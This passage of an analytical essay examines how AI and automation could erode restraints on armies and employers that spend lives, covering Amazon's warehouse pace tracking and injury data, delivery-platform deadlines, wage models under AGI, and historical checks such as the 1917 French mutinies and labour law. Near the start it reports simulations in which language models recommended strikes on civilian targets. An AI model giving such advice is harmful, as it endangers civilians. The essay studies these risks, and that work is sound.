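Software also changes which limits commanders want. When finding one junior militant took analysts weeks, an army had little reason to look for thousands of them. Once software can list them with little effort, the remaining obstacle is the expected harm to bystanders, and commanders may relax the rules on such harm so they can use the list. Speed weakens the rules further. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that targeting could outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move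 faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The danger that AI systems themselves undervalue lives is the least proven so far, but it would matter more if officers started approving a language model's plans after looking at them for only a minute. In Drinkall's simulations, Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per conflict and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. If an army relied on such advice, its choice of model would affect how many civilians it endangered.

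## Would AI-run industry wear workers out or do without them?

Employers, like armies, use software to score people, and workers with low scores can lose their jobs. This algorithmic management is already common in warehouses and food delivery, where firms still need large numbers of workers. Economists have also modelled what would happen to wages if AI could eventually do the work.

### How software sets the pace

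The most detailed account is of Amazon, whose US warehouses employed more than 740,000 people in 2023. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) presents an 18-month investigation by the majority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, whose chairman, Bernie Sanders, was a long-standing critic of the company. The nearly 500 workers who volunteered their stories weren't a random sample, but the staff also obtained internal company documents.

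Scanners log every item a worker handles. Software uses the scans to calculate an hourly rate, the average number of seconds between items and the minutes spent idle. In one packing job, the expected rate was 600 parcels an hour, or one every six seconds. One man got a written warning for 48 idle minutes, although he told his manager he had been going to the toilet and the manager excused 14 of them.

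Each week the system compares people doing the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5 percent may get a warning. Repeated warnings lead to dismissal, though Amazon told the committee that it dismisses very few people this way. Amazon says it bases its expectations on what a site's team achieves in a given week, adjusted for the season, so it asks only for what the vast majority have shown they can do.

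### Why a target can keep rising

A target based on past performance can rise because workers meet it. Imagine ten workers who handle 200, 210, 220 and so on up to 290 items an hour, with a target equal to the average of the fastest two, 285. If everyone below the target closes half the gap, the group's average rises from 245 to 265, and the target rises to 286. After a few more rounds, nearly everyone works at close to 290. Anyone who then slows down by 2 percent drops to the bottom, so even the fastest worker has to worry about the ranking. If all ten speed up by 2 percent a month to stay safe, they will be 27 percent faster after a year, but their ranking will be the same.

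Amazon says it bases its targets on what most workers achieve, not on the fastest few, so the pressure starts lower. The targets can still rise if slow workers speed up or leave, and they could fall if everyone slowed down together. Factory workers paid by the piece have often slowed down together because they knew managers would cut the pay per piece if they saw how fast people could work. A slowdown is harder to organise among hundreds of people at separate screens, many of whom will be gone within months. The committee published no figures showing Amazon's targets rising from year to year.

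Food delivery in China is a clearer case. In 2020 the magazine Renwu reported that the maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders ran red lights and rode against the traffic to avoid fines for lateness. The platforms' software learned from these faster trips and shortened the deadlines for later riders. In the first half of 2017, Shanghai's police recorded one delivery rider killed or injured every two and a half days. But that count isn't adjusted for the number of trips, so it can't show how much of the danger came from the deadlines.

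The platforms have since changed some of this, partly because regulators told them in 2021 to stop using their strictest estimates as targets. Meituan, the largest, now logs riders out after 12 hours. It also said it would replace fines for lateness with a points system by the end of 2025, but riders paid per delivery still have a reason to hurry.

### What the injury figures show

Amazon has to report every injury that needs more than first aid. These are the rates per 100 full-time workers that the Senate HELP Committee compiled from official data:

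| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon claims that its injury rate fell 28 percent between 2019 and 2023, which roughly fits the table, and that injuries that caused workers to miss at least a day of work fell 75 percent. Its deliveries got faster over the same period, which it attributes to keeping goods closer to customers instead of pushing people harder. But 2019 was an unusually bad year. The injury rate had risen 24 percent since 2017, so in 2023 it was only about 10 percent lower than in 2017.

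The right-hand column also makes Amazon look better than it should, because nearly 80 percent of the workers it covers are Amazon's. All US warehouses, large and small, averaged 4.8 injuries in 2023, so Amazon's rate was 36 percent higher. (The committee says 31 percent, which doesn't match the rates it reports.) The rate at warehouses run by other companies was slightly more than half of Amazon's. Amazon replies that its delivery operations did better than other couriers, with 6.3 injuries against an average of 9.7.

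None of these comparisons isolates the effect of speed, since jobs at other companies may differ in many ways. Amazon's internal studies came closer to isolating it. In 2020 Project Soteria analysed 423,000 employees over 28 weeks to find out why injuries had fallen 40 percent below 2019 levels early in the pandemic. It credited Amazon's decisions to stop giving warnings for slow work and to allow unlimited unpaid time off. It also found that at some sites a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed. The Soteria team wanted to keep the pause on warnings while it studied further, but Amazon's leaders refused and asked for ideas that wouldn't slow down work or deliveries. When the warnings resumed that October, Amazon flagged only the slowest 3 percent of workers, but it later went back to 5 percent.

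The pandemic also changed many other things, however, and a worker already in pain may slow down and get a warning before reporting an injury. In 2022 a second Amazon team disputed Soteria's later work and found fewer injuries among faster workers. That finding has a similar weakness, because injured people work slowly. The team also had no data on the rates managers expected, which matters because a naturally quick worker may be in much less danger than one struggling to reach the same speed.

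Project Elderwand, another internal study, looked for a safe limit for people who pick items from shelves that robots bring to them. It suggested 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, when the average was 2,398. According to the committee, Elderwand estimated that this limit would cut the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1 percent. That is probably too high. The limit would reduce the number of picks by exactly the same percentage, and Elderwand also estimated that each extra 100 picks raised the risk of injury by only 0.7 to 0.9 percent, which implies a cut in risk of 3 to 4 percent. Amazon tested software to enforce breaks, says it didn't work, and never imposed the limit.

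Job rotation looked more promising. In a trial at one warehouse in Washington state, muscle and joint injuries halved when pickers spent at least a quarter of the shift on other work. Their speed fell at first from 300 items an hour to 260, then rose above 300. The trial lasted only about three months, but it suggests that employers can protect workers without losing much output.

Amazon also cites a Washington judge who heard six weeks of testimony and ruled that the state's regulator hadn't shown the pace of work to be hazardous. The ruling was upheld on appeal, but it doesn't establish that the pace is safe. In December 2024 Amazon settled federal cases about similar hazards by paying $145,000 and agreeing to company-wide safety measures.

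### Software, turnover or contracts?

Amazon's sites have very different injury rates even though the company tracks speed throughout its network. One warehouse in Spokane had 27 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, while nearly a third of Amazon's warehouses were no worse than the industry average, so the goods, the building and the managers must matter too. Employers also set a punishing pace with stopwatches and assembly lines long before they had tracking software.

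Turnover makes the pressure more dangerous. The New York Times reported in 2021 that before the pandemic, Amazon's hourly workforce turned over at about 150 percent a year, or an average stay of about eight months. An employer has little reason to prevent a back injury that takes five years to develop if hardly anyone stays that long. One worker in Indiana described the policy to the committee as "get you in, wear you out, get you out". But the replacement cost, R, wasn't negligible. According to an internal memo from 2021, which the news site Recode published a year later, Amazon could run out of people to hire in the United States by 2024.

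The penalty, P, is small. The federal fine for a serious safety violation is capped at just over $16,000, and inspectors proposed less than $300,000 in total fines for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years.

Weak contracts explain more of the harm in China, where the platforms don't employ most of their riders and riders bear much of the cost of a crash, than at Amazon, whose warehouse workers are employees. But even an employee has good reason to fear a warning if the company can easily dismiss them. The evidence doesn't show precisely how much of the harm comes from weak contracts and how much from the software. Software that identifies the slowest worker at almost no cost is most dangerous where companies can also fire and replace people cheaply.

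Sanders said that Amazon treats injured workers "as disposable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Fosters Unsafe Warehouses, Sanders Investigation Finds* (2024). Most of the injuries are strains and sprains, which are far less serious than the deaths in the Hawks Nest tunnel. The word "expendable" best describes the cases where Amazon left workers with permanent injuries it knew how to prevent.

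Amazon is also trying to reduce its need for workers. In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal plans to use robots to avoid hiring more than 600,000 workers by 2033. Amazon said the documents reflected the view of one team.

### AI in charge of human hands

AI may learn to run factories long before there are enough robots to staff them. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect an early phase in which AI directs human workers. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI could monitor their work and tell each of them what to do next. Since AI would also do most office work, many former office workers would take up manual jobs.

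In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output could rise about tenfold. They multiply three factors: twice as much output from each worker, three times as much from better-run firms, and twice as many manual workers. The product is twelve, which they round down. They base the first factor on today's best workers, who produce perhaps 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.

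In some workplaces, people may not be physically able to double their output. Amazon's average picker already exceeded Elderwand's limit by 24 percent, and twice the average would be nearly two and a half times the limit. AI could also raise output in gentler ways, by preventing mistakes or cutting the time workers wait for parts. An employer who cares only about output would use these methods and push workers harder too.

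This phase could last for years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that once robots can build more robots, their number could double about every year at first. By their count, companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. Reaching a billion from there would take about 13 doublings, or 13 years at a steady pace. It would take about six years if the growth rate itself doubled after every three doublings, a figure in the middle of their range. Converting existing factories to make robots could shorten the wait.

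### Well paid or driven hard?

Wages for physical work might rise in this phase, but Davidson and Hadshar are less sure of this if many more people start looking for such work. They also note that AI instructions could make workers more interchangeable. B, the gain from getting a task done, would then rise while R fell.

Under their own factors, wages could rise or fall. Suppose twice as many workers produce twelve times as much, and workers' share of the revenue stays the same. If prices fall to a twelfth, total revenue doesn't change, and each worker earns half as much as before. If prices fall only to a quarter, revenue triples, and each worker earns 50 percent more. Even a worker on half pay could buy six times as many factory goods as before, though not more land.

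Workers can also be well paid and still be worked hard. Ford's new assembly line was so unpleasant that the company's turnover reached 370 percent in 1913. The next year, Ford roughly doubled pay to $5 a day and kept the line running. Its workers could quit, so the company had to pay them more to put up with the pace.

People who can't leave would do worse. Under Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers would use more force on them if being directed by AI made their work more valuable and the loss of office jobs left them fewer alternatives. A government racing a rival might also order people into factories. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have an advantage in such rapid industrial growth.

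### Three models of wages

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a race between automating tasks and building the machines to do them. The table shows a simplified version with invented numbers. There are 100 workers, and each unit of output takes one hour of work, split among many tasks. People can do every task, but machines can do only the automated ones.

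| Tasks automated | Machines | Output per hour | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 200 | 200 | 2 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 99% | 5,000 | 5,100 | 1 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 20,100 | 1 |

When 90 percent of tasks are automated, the workers can keep only 900 of the 1,000 machines busy. Machine owners compete for workers, who therefore receive nearly all the gains. By 99 percent, automation has advanced faster than machine-building. The tasks that only people can do need 51 workers, and the other 49 have to compete with machines, so everyone's pay falls to what a machine earns. Building another 15,000 machines would then raise pay to 100. Once machines can do every task, building more of them no longer raises pay.

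Real wages wouldn't swing this much, because machine owners would always earn something. Korinek and Suh also find that wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex to automate.

Pascual Restrepo, another economist, assumes in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) that AGI can do all valuable work. He expects the economy to automate everything that would otherwise hold back growth and perhaps leave some less essential work to people. Their pay settles at the cost of the computing that could do the same job. If $4 of computing can replace an hour of a bookkeeper's time, she earns about $4 an hour. She may not be poor, but her work adds little to the economy. If workers start with half of all income and output grows a thousandfold while their pay stays the same, their share falls to 0.05 percent.

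Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth tends to push wages down to bare subsistence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz suggest that machines could have the same effect by competing with people for land and energy. Suppose a hectare feeds five people, and the owner of a data centre will pay $20,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. A farmer has to match that rent, so food costs at least $4,000 a year per person. Someone who earns $3,000 a year can't afford enough food, however much the economy produces.

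### What could keep people well off

Low wages needn't mean poverty, because people can have other income. In the last row of the table, the machines earn 20,000 in total. A worker who owned one-thousandth of them would receive 20, twice the best wage in the table. A 10 percent tax on the machines' earnings, divided equally, would also give each worker 20.

Demand for human service could also help workers, because many people may still want a human nurse, priest or musician even if a machine is just as good. If machine owners spent 1 percent of their income on such services, each of the 100 workers would get another 2. This income would grow with the economy, but the workers would depend on the owners' tastes for it.

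With this much output, it is hard to fault the optimists' claim that everyone could be well off. This possibility appears even in two works that are mainly about what could go wrong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a possible future with enough abundance to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy, and Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, accepts that AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

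The poorer half of American households owns only about 1 percent of the country's shares. If the 50 poorest workers in the example owned 1 percent of the machines, they would get 4 each, less than half the best wage. They could buy more of the machines while wages were high, but only if they knew that the high wages were temporary. Redistribution doesn't require this foresight, but it does require a government that still cares about workers after it stops needing them. Neither income from shares nor redistribution would be enough if the price of land rose faster than the payments.

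### When would the danger be greatest?

None of these models includes injuries or deaths, so the timings below are inferences from how each one works.

| Model | Likeliest time to use people up | Likeliest time to abandon them |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | After AI can direct work, before robots are plentiful | When robots become cheaper than human hands |
| Korinek and Suh | While many machines wait for a few human tasks | When automation overtakes machine-building |
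| Restrepo | While growth still depends on some human work | Gradually, as people's share of income shrinks |
| Korinek and Stiglitz | No particular time | When machines outbid people for land and energy |

Workers are most at risk of overwork while their labour is valuable. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers are also scarce during that period, so employers have a reason to keep them healthy. In Davidson and Hadshar's scenario, workers may be both valuable and easy to replace, which is worse for them.

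Workers could be abandoned suddenly in the simplified version of Korinek and Suh's model, where pay falls from 10 to 1 between two rows. In Restrepo's version, governments would have more time to respond, but there might never be a crisis that forced them to. The same worker could also be worn out first and abandoned later. A picker who ruins her back at 35, while employers still need human pickers, may have spent her savings on treatment by the time wages collapse, and she would be too injured to work as a nurse.

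## What has stopped states and firms from spending lives, and would it survive automation?

Soldiers have refused orders, voters have turned against wars, and courts and laws have made employers pay for injuries. Most of these restraints raise P, the penalty a decision-maker expects for a death. Refusal lowers B, the benefit, because a general gains nothing from an attack his soldiers won't carry out. Several of these restraints depend on someone needing the people they protect, so they would weaken if AI took over the work.

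### The French mutinies of 1917

On 16 April 1917 the French army attacked the Chemin des Dames, a ridge north-east of Paris. Its commander, Robert Nivelle, had promised to break through the German lines. By early May the army had lost 147,000 men, including 40,000 dead, according to Chemins de mémoire's *1917*, a French government page. Soldiers resting behind the lines then began refusing to return to the trenches. They demonstrated for peace, better food and more leave, and seldom harmed their officers.

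Historians disagree about how far the refusals spread. Leonard V. Smith, in *Chemin des Dames/Mutinies*, finds them in nearly half of all French divisions and estimates that 25,000 to 30,000 men mutinied. A museum fact sheet, Caverne du Dragon's *Les mutineries du Chemin des Dames (1917)* (2016), gives 68 infantry divisions, about two-thirds of the total, and 59,000 to 88,000 men. According to Ducoulombier's *Une nouvelle histoire des mutineries de 1917* (2010), the historian André Loez excluded about a hundred poorly documented incidents and still counted 111 mutinies in 61 divisions.

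Even by the highest count, the mutineers were a small minority, but the command had too few reliable troops to crush them. Courts martial tried 3,427 men and sentenced 554 to death, but the army shot only a few dozen. Counts range from 23 to 57, partly because the higher ones include men who had disobeyed individually rather than as part of the mutinies.

Philippe Pétain replaced Nivelle in mid-May and gave up high-casualty offensives in a directive of 19 May. He also improved the soldiers' leave, food and bedding. When the French attacked again, at Verdun in August and La Malmaison in October, they had limited aims and light losses. Pétain's admirers credit these reforms with ending the mutinies. Loez argues that disobedience stopped the offensives until the autumn, against Pétain's wishes, and that politicians, not Pétain, kept the number of executions down. The dates partly support Loez.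 The mutinies peaked between 30 May and 7 June, after the directive, so the new policy didn't calm the army at once.

Other armies took on some of the danger. According to Chemins de mémoire, the British attacked at Ypres that summer to relieve the French and lost 300,000 men. Pétain, meanwhile, wanted to wait for "the Americans and the tanks".

Autonomous weapons would give a commander enough forces certain to obey, which the French command lacked in 1917. Infantrymen would lose little if robots attacked in their place, but people whom soldiers might have refused to shoot would be in more danger.

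### How voters count the dead

Casualty sensitivity is how far a public's support for a war falls as its own dead increase. The political scientist John Mueller, in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties, including the wounded, rose tenfold. If casualties rise from C₀ to C, then

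fall in support = 15 × log₁₀(C / C₀)

Under this formula, support for a government falls by 4.5 points when casualties rise from 1,000 to 2,000, but by less than a tenth of a point when they rise from 100,000 to 101,000. Each extra casualty therefore reduces support least in the bloodiest wars, where protection matters most.

Voters judge a war by more than its death toll. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue in *Paying the Human Costs of War* (2009) that Americans will tolerate heavy losses if they expect to win and think the war is right. That would help explain why British and French politicians could keep fighting through 1916.

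Democracies seem to lose fewer people in war. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2010), in *Bear Any Burden?*, studied wars between states from 1900 to 2005 and found that highly democratic states suffered significantly fewer deaths. They attribute this to leaders' fear of their own citizens. But democracies may also pick easier wars, or be rich enough to buy better weapons.

How an army recruits also matters. Horowitz, Simpson and Stam found that volunteer armies suffer far fewer casualties than conscript ones, and that volunteer armies of democracies suffer especially few. They compare conscription to seizing property, which people tend to waste because they didn't pay full price for it. In other words, conscription lowers R, the cost of replacing a soldier. But states also tend to conscript for their largest and most desperate wars, which would kill more soldiers however the army was recruited.

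Voters may object less when the dead come from families with little influence. The Nation's *Unequal Sacrifice* reviews research by Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen, who compared casualty records with census data and found that poorer and less educated Americans are more likely to die in combat. In 1969 the United States replaced its old draft with a lottery. Atkinson and colleagues write that the country then cut troop numbers and used more air power, although senior officials admitted that this was unlikely to bring victory. The timing suggests the lottery may have contributed to the change, but President Nixon had promised to bring troops home anyway.

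### Wars without coffins

Machines reduce the deaths that voters object to, so they may make wars easier to start. Jonathan Caverley argues that the average voter pays little for a war fought with expensive equipment, since the rich pay most of the taxes and somebody else does the fighting. She may then support wars that she would reject if she had to pay for them or fight in them. The last chapter of his book (*Conclusion*, 2014) reports that the United States lost over 47,000 people in combat in Vietnam, and that its enemies lost about as many in the Tet Offensive of 1968 alone. In a roundtable on the book at ISSF, an online forum on international security, one contributor objects that autocrats may bear even less of the burden of war and can press the poor into service.

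Survey experiments test part of this argument by describing the same mission to different people and changing only the weapon. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke reported in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015) that Americans were more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops, though the purpose of the attack also affected support. Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace found in 2016 that support for drone strikes dropped when people heard that the strikes broke international law. Foreign deaths can therefore reduce public support for a government if people hear about them.

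Foreign civilian deaths seem to reduce public support for a government much less than deaths among its own people. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that invading Iran would kill 20,000 American soldiers. About 60 percent said they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city instead if it killed 100,000 civilians. The share hardly changed when the strike killed 2 million. People answering a survey know that nobody will die, so the figures may exaggerate what they would accept in a real war. Still, a government that fought with robots could expect little protest over its own losses and only limited protest over the people its robots killed.

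Public opinion can protect people who aren't useful, such as pensioners, but only while a government has to fear elections or unrest.

### Making employers pay for injuries

An American worker hurt in 1900 usually had to prove in court that his employer had been negligent. He could lose if he had been careless, if a coworker had caused the accident or if the judge thought he had accepted the risk by taking the job. Crystal Eastman, a lawyer, investigated 526 deaths at work around Pittsburgh in 1906–07. More than half of the married men's families got $100 or less from the employer.

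Most US states passed workers' compensation laws between 1911 and 1920. These laws made employers pay for injuries regardless of who was at fault, though usually only part of the lost wages. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a guard on a machine costs $30 a year and prevents one death every 50 years. The guard saves the employer $2 a year if a death costs him $100, and $60 a year if it costs him $3,000, so he saves money by buying it only in the second case.

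Workers' compensation had mixed effects on job deaths. James Chelius found in 1976 that deaths from machinery had fallen in states that adopted it, relative to the rest of the country. Price Fishback, an economic historian, found in 1987 that deaths in coal mines had risen. Miners worked in scattered underground rooms where a foreman might look in once a day, so their employers had no cheap way to make them safer. Miners were also paid by the ton, and better insurance may have made them less willing to spend unpaid time propping up the roof. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi later estimated that without workers' compensation, American job deaths around 1980 would have been a fifth to a third higher.

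The protection also depends on which injuries and workers the law covers. West Virginia's compensation scheme didn't cover silicosis when the men at Hawks Nest were breathing silica dust. Delivery riders often lack cover today because platforms treat them as self-employed. Injured gig workers in several countries told Human Rights Watch that they had no compensation or sick pay (*EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections*, 2026).

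The European Union's platform work directive, adopted in 2024, could extend employers' duties to many of these people. If a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that a platform that fails to do so may owe holiday pay and social security contributions. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and the European Commission estimates that one in five has the wrong employment status, which would be 8.6 million.

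A platform that had to pay for crashes would have more reason to keep experienced riders. Human Rights Watch cites a German study in which riders had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, but about five in their first year on the job.

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). A trade union researcher fears that the Czech government will use the change in law to weaken other labour protections. The EU can fine countries that are late, but the fines are small. In 2025 its court fined Germany €34 million, about 40 cents per resident, over another directive.

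Liability protects only people who have an employer, and it gives the employer a reason to replace them. If a delivery platform buys robots to avoid paying for crashes, the riders it replaces are safer but lose their income.

### Laws against forced labour

The Forced Labour Convention of 1930 defines forced labour as work that people do under threat of a penalty and haven't volunteered for. Governments may make convicts work but may not hire them out to private companies, as Alabama did. The convention also exempts compulsory military service, so a state can conscript a man and send him to his death without breaking it. A second convention, from 1957, bans forced labour for economic development, among other purposes.

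Most countries have ratified both, although the United States never ratified the first. The International Labour Organization (ILO) and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, and that states had imposed it on 3.9 million of them. The total isn't comparable with the ILO's older estimate of 12.3 million, because the methods changed.

In Myanmar, outside pressure under the conventions seems to have helped reduce forced labour, but only while the generals wanted better relations abroad. In 1998 an ILO inquiry reported that the army forced villagers to carry its supplies and sometimes to walk ahead of the troops through suspected minefields. Two years later the ILO asked its members to review their dealings with the country, the first time it had taken such a step. Myanmar let in an ILO official in 2002 and accepted a complaints procedure in 2007, and forced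 labour declined. It grew again after the coup of 2021.

A ban on forced labour doesn't depend on anyone needing the workers, but it does nothing for people whose labour nobody wants.

### Laws about machines

Laws can also require a person to take part in decisions that software could make alone. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law that stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the law because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

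From July 2027, a California employer that relies mainly on software to make a decision must have a person confirm it from the underlying data or other evidence, such as interviews, and can't use a result that nobody can confirm. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that the law is narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025, which also covered contractors, hiring and the assignment of work. The EU directive also bans dismissal by algorithm, but only on platforms.

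Having to find evidence makes it harder to approve a name after 20 seconds, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender's target list. But neither law limits how fast people have to work. A manager could confirm that a picker was among the slowest 5 percent and then lawfully dismiss her. A companion law in California makes employers announce when automation causes mass layoffs but doesn't prevent the layoffs.

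Talks on autonomous weapons have moved more slowly. In November 2026, a United Nations conference in Geneva gave a group of experts two years to draft international rules and advise on whether to make them binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year, and in October 163 states had backed a call to negotiate one.

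About 100 countries at the UN talks wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The 128 parties to the weapons convention decide by consensus, so even one of them can block a treaty, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. The willing states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did when they banned landmines in 1997, but it would not include the countries whose weapons worry them most.

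The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. Such a treaty would still allow robots to carry water or evacuate the wounded, and it would keep some people able to refuse an order to kill.

### Comparing the restraints

| Restraint | Does it depend on people being needed? | Could it help people who are no longer needed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
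| Refusal | Yes | No | Machines can replace those who refuse |
| Public opinion | Only indirectly | Yes, if they can vote | Foreign deaths count for less |
| Injury liability | Yes, because someone must employ them | No | It encourages firms to automate |
| Forced-labour law | No | No | It allows conscription |
| Workplace AI law | Yes, because someone must employ them | Hardly | It doesn't limit the pace of work |
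| Autonomous-weapons law | No | Yes, if it keeps soldiers who can refuse to shoot them | The leading military powers resist it |

Governments can extend liability to new workers and injuries by statute, but they can't restore an army's need for soldiers that way. Nearly all these restraints developed to stop employers and armies from treating workers and soldiers as expendable, and few require anyone to feed a person who has no job.

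### Building new restraints

Giving people a share of AI income, through stock or a public dividend, would address that gap. The main objection is that most people don't live in the countries where the leading AI companies are. An American fund would have no obligation to a garment worker in Bangladesh who lost her job to American software. Even if companies gave shares to people everywhere, the value of hers would depend on foreign courts and a government she can't vote out.

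Another proposal would require human consent before a government uses force at home. For instance, ten officers might have to approve before armed machines could operate inside the country. If each officer independently had a 30 percent chance of refusing an unlawful order, the chance of at least one refusal would be 97 percent. But a ruler planning a coup would choose the officers. If he found ten who would each refuse only 1 percent of the time, the chance would fall to about 10 percent. By contrast, the tens of thousands of French soldiers who mutinied in 1917 had not been selected for loyalty. Choosing the officers at random from a large pool would strengthen the safeguard, provided the ruler couldn't change the rules or reprogram the machines.

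Rivals could also agree to limits and inspect each other, which would ease the pressure of an arms race. Inspection has worked for weapons that are easy to count. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's compliance. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left and accused Russia of cheating. Software is much harder to count, so a deal on AI might cover specialised chips and large data centres instead. The main objection is that the same data centre can be used to design medicines or plan air strikes.
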